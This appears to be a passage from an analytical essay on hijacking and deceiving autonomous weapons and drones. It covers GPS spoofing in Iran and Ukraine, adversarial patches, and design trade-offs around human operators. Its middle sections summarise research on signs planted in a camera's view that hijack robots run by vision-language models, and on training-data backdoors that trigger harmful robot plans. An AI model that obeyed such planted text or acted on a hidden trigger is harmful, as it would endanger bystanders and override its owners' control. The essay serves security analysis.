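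American experts doubted nearly every step of Iran's account. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, they said that Iran would first have had to find a stealth aircraft, and that its radar was not good enough to do so. It would then have had to jam the military GPS signal at high altitude for a long time and replace it with a fake one that the drone's encrypted system would accept. Most thought it more likely that the drone had malfunctioned and glided to a rough landing. Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general, added that a country with such an ability would not want to reveal it. A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous".

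Raduege's objection assumes that Iran chose to publicise the method, but The Christian Science Monitor says its source did not know at first that his account would be published. The encryption may not have mattered either. Shepard and colleagues, who call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", mention a conjecture that the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civilian GPS if jamming blocked the military signals. Nobody outside the programme can say whether this is true. The case remains unproven, since Iran had an obvious reason to boast and the United States had an obvious reason to deny the claim, but there is now other evidence that spoofing works in a conflict.

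### False positions in the war in Ukraine

In May 2026 Lithuania accused Russia of using spoofing to send Ukrainian strike drones into NATO countries. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters with a reach of 450 kilometres, up from three transmitters at the start of 2025. On May 7 a stray drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On May 19 a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia.

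Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*, which retells a report by *The Telegraph*, describes how Russia diverts drones toward Europe. The Russians first jam the drone's satellite receiver with a burst of noise, then send a false signal, stronger than any other, while the receiver is searching for one. The false signal places the drone much deeper inside Russia than it is, so the drone turns west. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, added that some transmissions carry a date that is wrong by years or decades, which can crash a drone's software.

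If that account is right, the Latvian depot is a stronger case than anything in the laboratory, because outsiders sent a false signal and an armed machine hit something its owners had not chosen. It is less clear whether anyone aimed it there. Ukraine says that Russia diverts the drones deliberately, and Russia denies steering them. Defense News also cites the Atlantic Council's explanation that drones flying along the Baltic coast drift into allied airspace when they lose their true position. The Texas results make precise steering at such distances look doubtful. But an armed drone that is off course is dangerous even if nobody has chosen a new target for it.

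People choose these drones' targets, but the drones navigate by themselves, and that was enough to make them vulnerable.

Ukraine uses the same methods in its own defence. A commander told Kyiv Post (*Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*) that a system called Lima can shift a weapon's calculated position by several kilometres, so that missiles fall in fields. Many of the targets are Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that explode on impact and that Russia now makes itself. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reported that spoofing had tricked some of them into landing. According to The Standard's *Why Iranian drones are hard to stop*, in two months of 2025 Ukraine neutralised 4,652 attack drones by electronic warfare and shot down just over 6,000. The electronic warfare figure includes jamming, so it overstates the effect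 of deception alone.

The advantage keeps shifting between Ukraine's jammers and Russia's drones. Shaheds carry antennas that suppress interfering signals. UNN's *Russia has equipped the "Shaheds" it uses to attack Kyiv* reported in October 2026 that new antennas had 32 elements instead of 16, which roughly doubles the number of transmitters Ukraine needs around each drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming had diverted about 40 percent of the drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn. *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (Dima, 2026) reported that by December, Shaheds were using their own sensors to keep flying from their last good GPS position.

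Both sides are also turning to cameras. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose earlier device was out of date within three months. The team then built a system that uses a neural network to navigate by sight. Such a drone can ignore false satellite signals, but its designers now have to consider what an attacker might put in front of the camera.

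### Patterns that a model misreads

Adversarial inputs such as the altered stop sign work because image-recognition models learn from labelled examples which combinations of pixels go with each label, and these are often not the features a person would use. A few pieces of tape that mean nothing to a driver can therefore change the label the model assigns.

An attacker with a copy of the model can find the right pieces of tape much more easily, by calculating which changes affect its output most. This is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and has to experiment on it from outside, or design the pattern on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Many of the highest success rates come from white-box tests, which assume knowledge that an enemy may not have, although one who has captured a working drone may be able to get it.

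Patterns also have to work when printed, in daylight and on a moving camera. In a fairly typical test, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) put patches along the edges of printed traffic signs and fooled a known model close to 80 percent of the time. The viewing angle made little difference, but success fell with distance, partly because the signs were only A4 size. Distance does not always reduce an attack's success. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) placed a 30-centimetre infrared display in front of real signs, and in one test the attack did poorly at 5 metres and better at 10 to 20.

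*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a higher success rate, 97 percent, in a test on ordinary cars. The researchers drove cars from two leading brands past altered signs on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each set-up, and cleared the car's memory between runs. They counted the attack as successful when the wrong sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen, which is a lesser effect than making the car brake.

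Attacks on aerial cameras are closer to military use. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide cars from software that finds vehicles in aerial images. In computer tests, the best method was to lay patterned strips on the ground around the car, which cut the software's confidence in its detections by 86 percent on average. Outdoors, a poster-sized pattern on the roof worked better than the strips, reducing confidence to roughly 20 to 34 percent of normal. Computer tests are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack will work outdoors. Woo and Lee also assumed full knowledge of the older YOLOv3 model they attacked, and they present their figures as an upper bound.

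*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that used a patterned umbrella to control how a drone moved. Many consumer drones can follow a person at a fixed distance. The software draws a box around the person in each video frame, and the drone flies forward if the box shrinks, since a smaller box normally means the person is walking away. The pattern made the box shrink while the person stood still, so the drone flew closer until it was near enough to catch with a net gun, or until it crashed.

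The umbrella worked every time against a drone that Xie and colleagues had built around a tracking model they knew. They also captured or crashed three commercial drones, two from DJI and a HoverAir X1, without access to the drones' software. They mainly targeted drones following within 20 metres. They point out that a stalking victim could use the method in self-defence. It would be a bad defence against a drone with a warhead, because it pulls the drone towards whoever is holding the umbrella.

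### Instructions planted in a scene

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and can write out what the robot should do next. Engineers like these models because they can handle situations that nobody programmed for. But the model processes any writing in the camera's view alongside the robot owner's instructions, and it may act on both.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small robotic car with another vehicle parked in its way, so the right decision was to stop. With no sign in view, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly told the car to go about 4 percent of the time. This rose to 88 percent with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93 percent with the sign off to one side. For InternVL, a smaller model, the rate was 17 percent with no sign, 54 percent with the sign on the obstacle and 42 percent with it to one side. GPT-4o's written reasoning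 mentioned a possible collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to move.

In a flight simulator, the researchers gave a drone a choice between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until they put a sign on the other one. With the sign there, it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92 percent of runs.

Some of the obvious signs failed, so the researchers had to search systematically for wording and colours that worked. They assumed an attacker who could query the same model and knew the robot's task and standing instructions, but could not see inside the model. A bystander might notice an English sign and raise the alarm, but signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked.

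Newer models may resist better than GPT-4o, which is old by the standards of late 2026, but later evidence from a simulator is not encouraging. In one set of experiments in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), planted instructions fully hijacked household robots in 34 of 40 runs, and the robots did not resist in any of the 40. Some robots later returned to their proper task but could not finish it because they had already ruined an object they needed, so a person who stepped in at that point would have been too late.

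The security company VicOne demonstrated such an attack on stage in Taiwan. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reports that VicOne's robot dog made a heart shape with its front legs when shown a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher laid a flyer with phrases about combat over the picture, the dog threw a punch. VicOne sells protection for robots and had trained the dog's model itself, so the demonstration illustrates the problem but does not measure how vulnerable other robots are.

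None of these machines was a weapon. A missile that finds its target by heat and shape can't obey a sign because it can't read. The risk arises when designers give a machine the ability to process language so that it can take spoken orders or handle unexpected situations. Armies may want both abilities.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model by tampering with its training data. The usual method is to add examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd word or a particular object, with the behaviour the attacker wants. Because the rest of the data is normal, the model still learns its proper job, but it switches to the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger appears.

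In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built an attack on robots that use a language model to plan their tasks. The paper was accepted for the 2026 IROS conference, a leading robotics meeting. In their setup, an unaltered general-purpose model sits on a central server, and each robot has a small set of extra parameters, called a soft prompt, which adapts the model to that robot's work. The attacker either supplies the data for tuning the soft prompt or does the tuning, and never touches the robot or the main model.

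Most of the experiments used two trigger words and poisoned a tenth of the training data. The team tried the attack on seven language models, ranging from GPT-2 Large to 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and DeepSeek. With a trigger in the request, the models produced the full harmful plan 97.3 to 100 percent of the time. Without one, they behaved normally in 99.4 to 100 percent of cases. These figures measure the models' written plans, not the behavior of robots.

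The physical demonstration used one robot, a Universal Robots UR5e arm with a gripper on a wheeled Segway base. Toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand were in front of it. A researcher asked it to serve an apple and added a nonsense word. The robot put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and cut the toy hand. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but one staged run can't show how often the plan would succeed in a real kitchen.

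An ordinary test would almost certainly miss this backdoor, because testers check whether a robot does its job, and this one does. On simulated household chores, the poisoned models succeeded slightly more often on average than clean ones. A tester would find the trigger only by luck, since the number of possible words and phrases is enormous.

Testers would notice a badly made backdoor because unrelated words can also set it off. When Al Nahian and colleagues planted ten triggers using the selection method of earlier studies, unrelated words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6 percent of the time. Their own method reduced that to 2.5 percent. They argue that existing detection tools also have more trouble finding several triggers than one, but they left a proper study of defences for later.

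The attacker still has to get the trigger word into the robot's instructions, which would be difficult on a closed military network. A trigger that the robot's camera can see avoids this problem. Zhan et al. (2026), in *BEAT*, used objects as triggers for robot-like agents that run on vision-language models. The attacks had success rates of up to 80 percent, and the agents still performed well on normal tasks. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a visible trigger that takes over a robot's whole movement, even if the attacker poisons only 1 percent of the training data.

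Attackers may be able to get access to training data fairly easily. Hobbyists and researchers share recordings of robot tasks online, and *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) found that people who train on these recordings trust them too readily. A few poisoned samples were enough to let a trigger word disable a real pick-and-place robot. An army would presumably be more careful about its sources. Still, comparing firmware with the version its maker approved can expose tampering, but this check doesn't work on a poisoned model, because the maker trained and approved the model with the poisoning already in it.

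### Turning correct behaviour against the owner

Spoofing, adversarial patterns and poisoned data all cause a machine to make an error. Paul Scharre's term "behavioural hacking" also covers tricks in which the machine makes no error. The philosopher David Danks, interviewed in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, uses the term more broadly to include the taped stop sign, which he also calls "passive hacking", and tricks that get people to damage their own systems. The narrower meaning is more useful here because a misread sign is plainly an error.

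Some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal when jamming begins. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" said that his unit starts jamming, waits for the drone to turn round, and stops. When the drone heads for its target again, the unit resumes jamming, and the drone can circle like this until it runs out of fuel. For a time the unit also sent drones a false command to reconnect to their operators, which made them fall to the ground. The false command was an ordinary hack, because the drones accepted an order from the wrong sender, while the jamming exploited a sensible response to losing the signal.

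It seems best to treat the circling as a design weakness, because the designers chose a response suited to accidents rather than to an opponent. It is hard to call it a vulnerability in the strict sense, since the owner did allow the drone to turn back and an engineer would find no bug in the code. Yet the enemy decides where and when the drone goes, and the owner loses the drone, which security is supposed to prevent.

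Russia's response supports that reading. According to Dima, the military analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko says that Russia now programs drones to keep flying for several kilometres after they lose contact. This defeats the jamming trick, but a drone that nobody can guide may come down on a square or a block of flats, a risk Russia seems willing to accept. An army that cared more about where its drones landed would have a harder choice, because an enemy can exploit any fixed response to a lost signal.

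Random behaviour would be harder to exploit, but Danks doubts that anyone in a chain of command would want to use a truly unpredictable weapon. Commanders need to know what a weapon will do, and an enemy who watches it long enough can learn to predict it too.

### Decoys, camouflage and human soldiers

Armies were fooling each other with dummy tanks and netting long before neural networks, and they still do. In one Russian raid in December 2025, 196 of the 466 Shaheds were decoys, according to Trench Art. For simple concealment, at least, a machine that misses a car under a patterned sheet seems no worse than a pilot who misses a tank under a net.

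Machines compare less well with human soldiers when a trick works only on software. *VFACamou* (2026) notes that patterns designed to defeat automatic detection are usually easy for people to see. A soldier watching the same video would notice a man in a garish, blotchy suit even if the software detected no one. Removing the soldier therefore removes a check that works against most current patterns. That check may not work for much longer, because *VFACamou* presents clothing meant to deceive both software and people, and reports that it greatly reduced detection by several models.

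People also make different mistakes from one another. One sentry may fall for a dummy that makes another suspicious, and once someone has inspected it up close, the others soon hear that it is fake. Copies of a model all make the same mistakes, and this common-mode failure lasts until the developers retrain the model and the army installs the new version. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools the model can also save it for the day of an attack.

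Soldiers have been tricked into firing on their own side and on civilians, so keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee protection against deception either. A machine with radar and infrared sensors might correctly identify a dummy tank that would fool a pilot. A fair comparison would test trained crews and autonomous systems against the same deceptions, but published trials of that kind are hard to find.

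## Whether cutting the radio link and the human operator makes a weapon safer

A weapon needs sensors, so its designers can only make them harder to fool, but they can leave out the radio. If a weapon cannot receive orders after launch, nobody can send it false ones. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that removing the human makes a takeover worse, because the operator is usually the reason the weapon has a radio. Vignard notes that some people argue armies need more autonomous weapons because enemies can jam communications.

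Cutting the radio link closes one way in for attackers, but it also stops the owner from sending the weapon orders or repairing it from a distance. The weapon will carry on even if the target turns out to be a bus, the two sides agree a ceasefire, or an engineer finds a dangerous flaw in its software just after launch. The owner can't find out where it is or whether anyone has tampered with it.

Armies have cut radio links mainly to counter jamming, with protection against hijacking as a side effect. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Electronic warfare has stopped thousands of drones, so cutting the link does help against jamming. Its benefit against hijacking is harder to measure because public cases of an enemy giving orders to an armed drone are rare,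 though one Ukrainian unit made Russian drones fall by sending a false command to reconnect.

Designers also have options between an ordinary radio and no link. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries orders and video without a radio signal that could be jammed. According to Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight. A designer could also fit a receiver that accepts only an order to abort. Someone who forged that order could stop the weapon but not redirect it.

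### Drones that finish an attack alone

A common compromise is to keep the operator in control until the last moment. In November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost its link while attacking what was probably a Russian tank. Its operator had already selected the target, and the drone guided itself the rest of the way. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, who describes the strike in Salon, also mentions a Ukrainian module that takes over for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds.

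Russia does the same with the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. It reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second version in September 2025. Bondar explains that the operator locks on to a target and the software then follows it by contrast and movement, without recognising whether it is a tank or a tractor. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from mid-2025, describes a similar arrangement in another Russian drone, the Tyuvik.

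These drones are not autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition, because a person picks the target. A hijacker has very little time to act once the drone has locked on, but before that the radio link is as exposed as any other. Someone who captured the link could choose the target, and if the link then failed, the rightful operator could not call the drone off. No such case is publicly known.

### The V2U

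Russia's V2U goes further, because its software can search for a target as well as follow one. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and usually has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. It appears to navigate by comparing camera images with stored images of the terrain, according to C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine Reveals AI-Guided Russian Drone Built with Foreign Components*. A pilot could also fly the early version over a mobile network, through a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian carrier. The carrier could presumably have blocked the card if anyone had identified it.

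V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had such modems. Bondar reports that those from October and November had no modem or other external communications, which she calls a clear transition towards fully autonomous operation. The transition may not have been complete, since the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported a Chinese modem on another V2U in early 2026, according to UNIAN's *Китайський МЕШ-модем "засвітився" на ще одному дроні окупантів*. It was a mesh modem, which can relay signals between drones. The V2U also comes in a reconnaissance version, which might have more use for a radio, but UNIAN does not say which version carried the modem.

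It is also unclear how autonomous the V2U is. Bondar cites a May 2025 report that seven of them left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. She attributes this to the drones' software. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so a pilot could have redirected at least some of the group.

Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says it is very achievable for such a drone to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, which look distinctive on a battlefield. But both armies also use civilian cars near the front, and the software would have great difficulty identifying those as targets unless it saw uniformed soldiers getting in.

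Ukraine can still shoot down a drone that has no radio link to jam. Censor.NET's *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* reports that a Ukrainian unit used interceptor drones to shoot down a V2U, which can fly for up to two hours.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The drones were unusual Molniyas, with a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer but no antenna for an operator. In Glavred's *"Плохой знак"*, Beskrestnov had already warned about a similar Molniya and called it a bad sign.

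Most of what is public about the strike comes from one investigation by *The New York Times*, which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Outlets that retold it disagree about what humans chose:

- The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, and that its software picked a target during the final stretch.
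- McAuliffe says that operators chose the station as a target area and the software chose the aim point. She calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's.
- Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece, says only that operators programmed the drone to fly towards the area.
- Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as having occurred "without a human in the loop".

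Whether operators chose the station or only the area matters for responsibility. In the first case, people decided what to destroy and the software selected which part of it to hit, while in the second the software selected what to destroy. The ICRC's definition probably covers the drone in both cases, since the software selected an object that nobody had picked out in advance.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It never reached the target its software had selected, apparently a propane tank, so the immediate cause of the deaths was bad flying rather than the choice of target. An operator with a video link might have steered round the building or broken off the attack. But operators who send drones at a petrol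 station in a city may not have tried very hard to spare the people near it.

There is good evidence that no operator controlled the drone at the end. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and investigators found no antennas. The evidence about what the software decided is weaker, because it depends on Ukrainian experts' reading of code that outsiders have not examined. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) also points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Officials showed reporters the remains of two other drones.

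Nobody hacked this drone, but the Ukrainian response shows how an opponent can try to counter a weapon that has no radio link to jam. Some of the drones failed to explode and their minicomputers were not encrypted, so investigators could read which kinds of object the software had learned to attack. Zaporizhzhia's defenders now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' camera-based image recognition, though it is not yet known whether this works.

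### Four designs compared

A weapon's exposure to hacking depends on more than whether it has a radio. The table compares four designs. Its entries are judgements based on how the attacks work, since nobody has published takeover rates for weapons.

| Design | Routes to takeover | Chance of noticing | Means of stopping it | Time an attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Command link, operator's console, onboard software | High, because the machine stops obeying, unless the attacker also fakes the video | The operator's controls, or an automatic response to a lost link | The flight, for the link; much longer for the console and software |
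| Human-approved | The same, plus the sensors and software that propose targets | Good before approval, poor once the weapon has locked on | Refusing approval; sometimes nothing after lock-on | Until lock-on, for the link; much longer for the rest |
| Human-supervised | The same, but the weapon needs no approval to fire | Depends on how closely someone is watching and on whether odd behaviour looks wrong | An order to abort, if it arrives in time | The whole deployment |
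| Silent after launch | Sensors, tampering before launch, physical capture | Very low until the weapon strikes the wrong thing or goes missing | Nothing the owner can do; others may shoot it down | The period before launch, then minutes or months in the field |

Human-supervised weapons are less secure than their position between the other designs suggests, because they have a link that an attacker can use and can fire without approval. An attacker who captures the link has no approval step to get past, and one who only blocks it may leave the weapon attacking unsupervised. An army worried about hijacking could improve on this design by either removing the link or requiring approval for each attack.

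Weapons without a radio link give hackers the fewest openings during an attack, but they can still be compromised before launch. Somebody has to load the terrain images, target categories and firmware, usually from a computer that has been connected to something else. Intruders reportedly attacked the distribution servers for Russia's "1001" firmware. If a similar intrusion altered the software of a drone without a radio link, its owner could not correct the problem after take-off.

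### Twenty minutes or six months

Vignard was writing about autonomous weapons in general in 2017, before any of these drones existed. The strength of her arguments depends heavily on how long the weapon is away, which could be 20 minutes for a drone or six months for an uncrewed vessel waiting at sea.

She asks how operators could know that a weapon was working correctly, and that nobody had compromised it, when it couldn't communicate. The silent drone's operators can rely on having checked it before launch, because 20 minutes leaves little time for anything to change. The check will miss flaws nobody knows about. Vignard cites an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before someone discovers and patches them, so the drone may well have some. But without a radio link, an attacker would have few ways to reach them during the flight other than through the drone's sensors.

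The silent vessel is in a much worse position, because its last check gets older every day. An enemy crew might find it, haul it out of the water, change its software and put it back. Seals and alarms would make this harder, but an alarm is little use if it cannot reach anyone. The owner would not find the vessel's silence suspicious, because it never sends messages.

Vignard argues that the longer a weapon is deployed, the more time an enemy has to find a flaw and use it unnoticed. She also asks whether an owner who found the flaw first could patch the weapon remotely, recall it, or at least make it shut down. With a silent vessel, the owner could do none of these. A time limit set before launch would eventually disarm it, but perhaps long after the flaw became known.

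An enemy has almost no time to study a drone during a single 20-minute flight, but the design stays in use much longer than any one drone. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interviewee says his side learns of a new Russian device every two or three weeks, when it manages to bring one down or finds one that did not explode. Ukraine can work on captured drones for as long as Russia keeps using the same software.

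Researchers at a Ukrainian defence institution estimated in The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can modify its weapons again after two or three. These figures cover countermeasures of every kind, so they are only a loose guide to hacking. They suggest that a short-lived drone can stay ahead if its makers keep changing it. A vessel without a radio link can't, because its software stays the same during months at sea.

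The vessel's owner could have it surface once a week to report its condition and collect updates. That would address much of Vignard's worry about integrity and repair, but it would also give an attacker a weekly opening. For a vessel that waits six months, the contact looks worth the risk if the owner can authenticate the messages properly. For a drone that flies for 20 minutes, there is hardly anything to repair in flight, and the main use of a link would be to call off the attack.

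Vignard's remaining argument is that operators who have grown used to unexpected behaviour from a machine-learning system may not recognise when an intruder has caused it. The system's designers may not be able to help, since they often cannot explain its decisions either.

This applies more to supervised weapons than to silent ones, which nobody is watching. With supervision, a long mission also becomes an advantage, because there is more time to detect a hijacking. The supervisor of a drone on a 20-minute flight may have a few seconds to decide whether a sharp turn is an evasive manoeuvre or a hijacking. The vessel's supervisor can compare its behaviour with last month's, ask an engineer, or send someone to look, provided that the attacker has not also falsified the vessel's reports.

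Vignard's arguments are strong against sending out a weapon for months with no radio link, and much weaker against a drone that flies without one for 20 minutes. Her paper is right to emphasise long deployments, but most of the weapons known to have operated without a link in Ukraine are closer to the 20-minute drone.

### What a person adds to security

People usually defend human control on moral or legal grounds. An operator can also be a security measure, like a guard or a lock, and can be evaluated as one. Vignard calls the human a "redundant safety feature", meaning a backup for when something else fails.

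An operator who must approve each attack provides a second check, because someone who has fooled the software still has to fool the person. This adds less if the operator sees only the drone's own video, with a box around an object and the word "tank" beside it, since a false picture may deceive both the operator and the software. A call to a unit that can see the road, or a view from a different drone, would make the check more independent. The drone's own video still helps when the trick works only on software, as with the garish patterns that hide a man from a detector but not from a soldier.

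Requiring human approval also delays attacks, which is usually seen as a drawback but can help against a hacker. An intruder who had compromised 100 weapons through one shared flaw would still need 100 approvals before all of them could fire, and somebody might become suspicious after the first few. But an intruder who has taken over the operators' console can approve the attacks himself, and one who has replaced the weapon's software can remove the approval step. The delay helps most when approval depends on something separate from the compromised computer, such as a physical switch in the firing circuit.

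Finally, an operator can be a witness. Gerald Mako warns in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that weapons with little or no data link may leave few records of an attack, such as operator logs or video. Investigators would then struggle to establish who was responsible, and a government could more easily deny what happened.

Mako cites a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He says that in about mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human involvement. Ukraine has not confirmed this. McAuliffe mentions reports that the drones were preprogrammed, so they may not have chosen the targets themselves. Two years later, the public cannot tell which account is right.

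The same lack of records would hamper an army that suspected hacking. It couldn't count on recovering the memory of a weapon with no radio link, and its investigators might have only fragments of the drone to work from. The minicomputers in the Russian Molniyas preserved a good deal of evidence, but it was the Ukrainians who recovered them.

### Operators who are fooled, locked out or too slow

One objection is that operators often fail at all of this. A hacked factory robot can falsely indicate to its operator that it is safe, the Vision 60 had a flaw that let an attacker lock the operator out, and weapon operators in one Pentagon test did not suspect an attack.

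Speed is a harder problem because better training can only partly solve it. An operator with 18 seconds left before impact will rarely detect a hijacking, understand it and respond in time. Vignard compares the danger with stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another before people can intervene. She suggests that two sides' weapons could escalate in the same way, and that an attacker might trigger this deliberately.

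These failures show that an operator is an unreliable safeguard, but not that a weapon is more secure without one. An operator who misses half of all intrusions still catches the other half, whereas the owner of a weapon with no radio link will probably catch almost none. But keeping an operator also requires a link, a console and a set of passwords, all of which attackers can target. In the last seconds of a short flight, after a person has chosen the target, the operator can do little and the link is still exposed, so cutting it then probably makes a takeover less likely.

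Governments differ on how much of the human role they want to keep. According to McAuliffe, Ukraine's defence ministry requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. Russian officials speak instead of being able to alter a system, deactivate it or limit its targets. A Molniya without an antenna fails most of that standard because nobody can alter or deactivate it in flight, though its operators can set limits before launch. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One told the *Financial Times* that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", as quoted in Semafor. That may be a good military argument, but it concerns how the two sides' weapons would perform against each other, and a weapon that performs well can still be hacked.

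The fourth premise is therefore too broad. Removing the human operator makes a takeover harder to notice and stop in every design. For weapons that stay out for weeks or months, this outweighs the benefit of having no radio link to attack. For short flights the two effects are closer, and which is larger depends on how well the army protects its radio and how carefully it checks the drone before launch.

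## Why a reliable weapon can still be an insecure one

A weapon that has almost never failed can still be easy for an enemy to turn against its owner. Reliability is how rarely a system fails under the conditions its owner expects, while security is how well it resists an attacker who chooses the conditions. An army that sends out a drone without a radio link has to trust the check it made before launch, and like most weapons testing, that check mainly shows whether the drone works.

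Reliability can be mistaken for security. A 2017 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, discusses trust in autonomous weapons in terms of operational need, averting risk and "engineering design reliability". That is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but an enemy will deliberately look for ways to make a weapon fail.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose engineers test a weapon 3,000 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent, so the engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the "rule of three": after *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need 30,000 tests without a failure.

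The calculation works only if the tests are a fair sample of the conditions the weapon will meet. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accounts for this by defining the probability of failure as the likelihood that a system will act against its operator's intentions "in a particular environment". He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The crossing was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there, and more test flights over Nevada would not have revealed it either.

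No enemy was involved in that case. An enemy would go looking for the date line.

A weapon could have a flaw that makes it shut down when it receives one particular eight-byte message. There are about 18 quintillion possible messages of that length, so if each of the 3,000 tests included one picked at random, the chance of hitting the right one would be roughly 1 in 6 quadrillion. The flaw would have practically no effect on the weapon's reliability. But an attacker who found it by reading the code could raise the failure rate from almost zero to 100 percent by sending that one message, without changing the weapon.

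Something similar has happened with encryption. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography the internet relies on. The flaws had been there from the start, but software that used this cryptography could have encrypted and decrypted messages correctly for years, so counting its errors would not have revealed them.

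Better testing helps, but it still leaves many errors in large programs for an attacker to choose from. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At those rates, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines, would still contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would probably never matter in flight, and many would be useless to an attacker, but an attacker needs only one that can be exploited.

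Testers may also be checking for the wrong things. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies related to autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) note that software is often insecure because its specification left out security requirements. A weapon built to such a specification could pass every test based on it and still accept commands from anyone. Some systems also keep learning after deployment, as Vignard points out, so the test results describe an earlier version of the system.

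Reliability does help security in one way, because operators are more likely to investigate strange behaviour in a machine that rarely malfunctions than in one that crashes every week.

### The same average, a different disaster

Even when two weapons have the same failure rate, the risk to an army depends on whether the failures come one at a time or all together. In a fleet of 1,000 drones that fly every mission together, each drone might have a 1 in 1,000 chance per mission of attacking the wrong target because of a random fault of its own, such as a badly soldered joint. On average, one drone fails per mission. None fail on about 37 percent of missions, and ten or more fail only about once in ten million missions, so a commander can plan for these losses.

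If all 1,000 drones instead had no random faults but shared a software flaw, which an enemy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting on any mission, the average loss would still be one drone per mission (1,000 drones multiplied by 1/1,000). But the army would lose no drones on 999 missions out of 1,000 and every drone at once on the other. This is a common-mode failure. Someone who compared only the averages would rate the two fleets as equally safe.

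The army could instead buy four types of drone, 250 of each, from four companies that share no code. Suppose each type has its own flaw, and the enemy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting each flaw on each mission. The chance that all four types get through a mission unharmed is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6 percent. The army would lose at least one type on about 1 mission in 250, about four times as often as it would suffer a loss with the single design. The chance of losing all four types on the same mission is (1/1,000)⁴, or one in a trillion.

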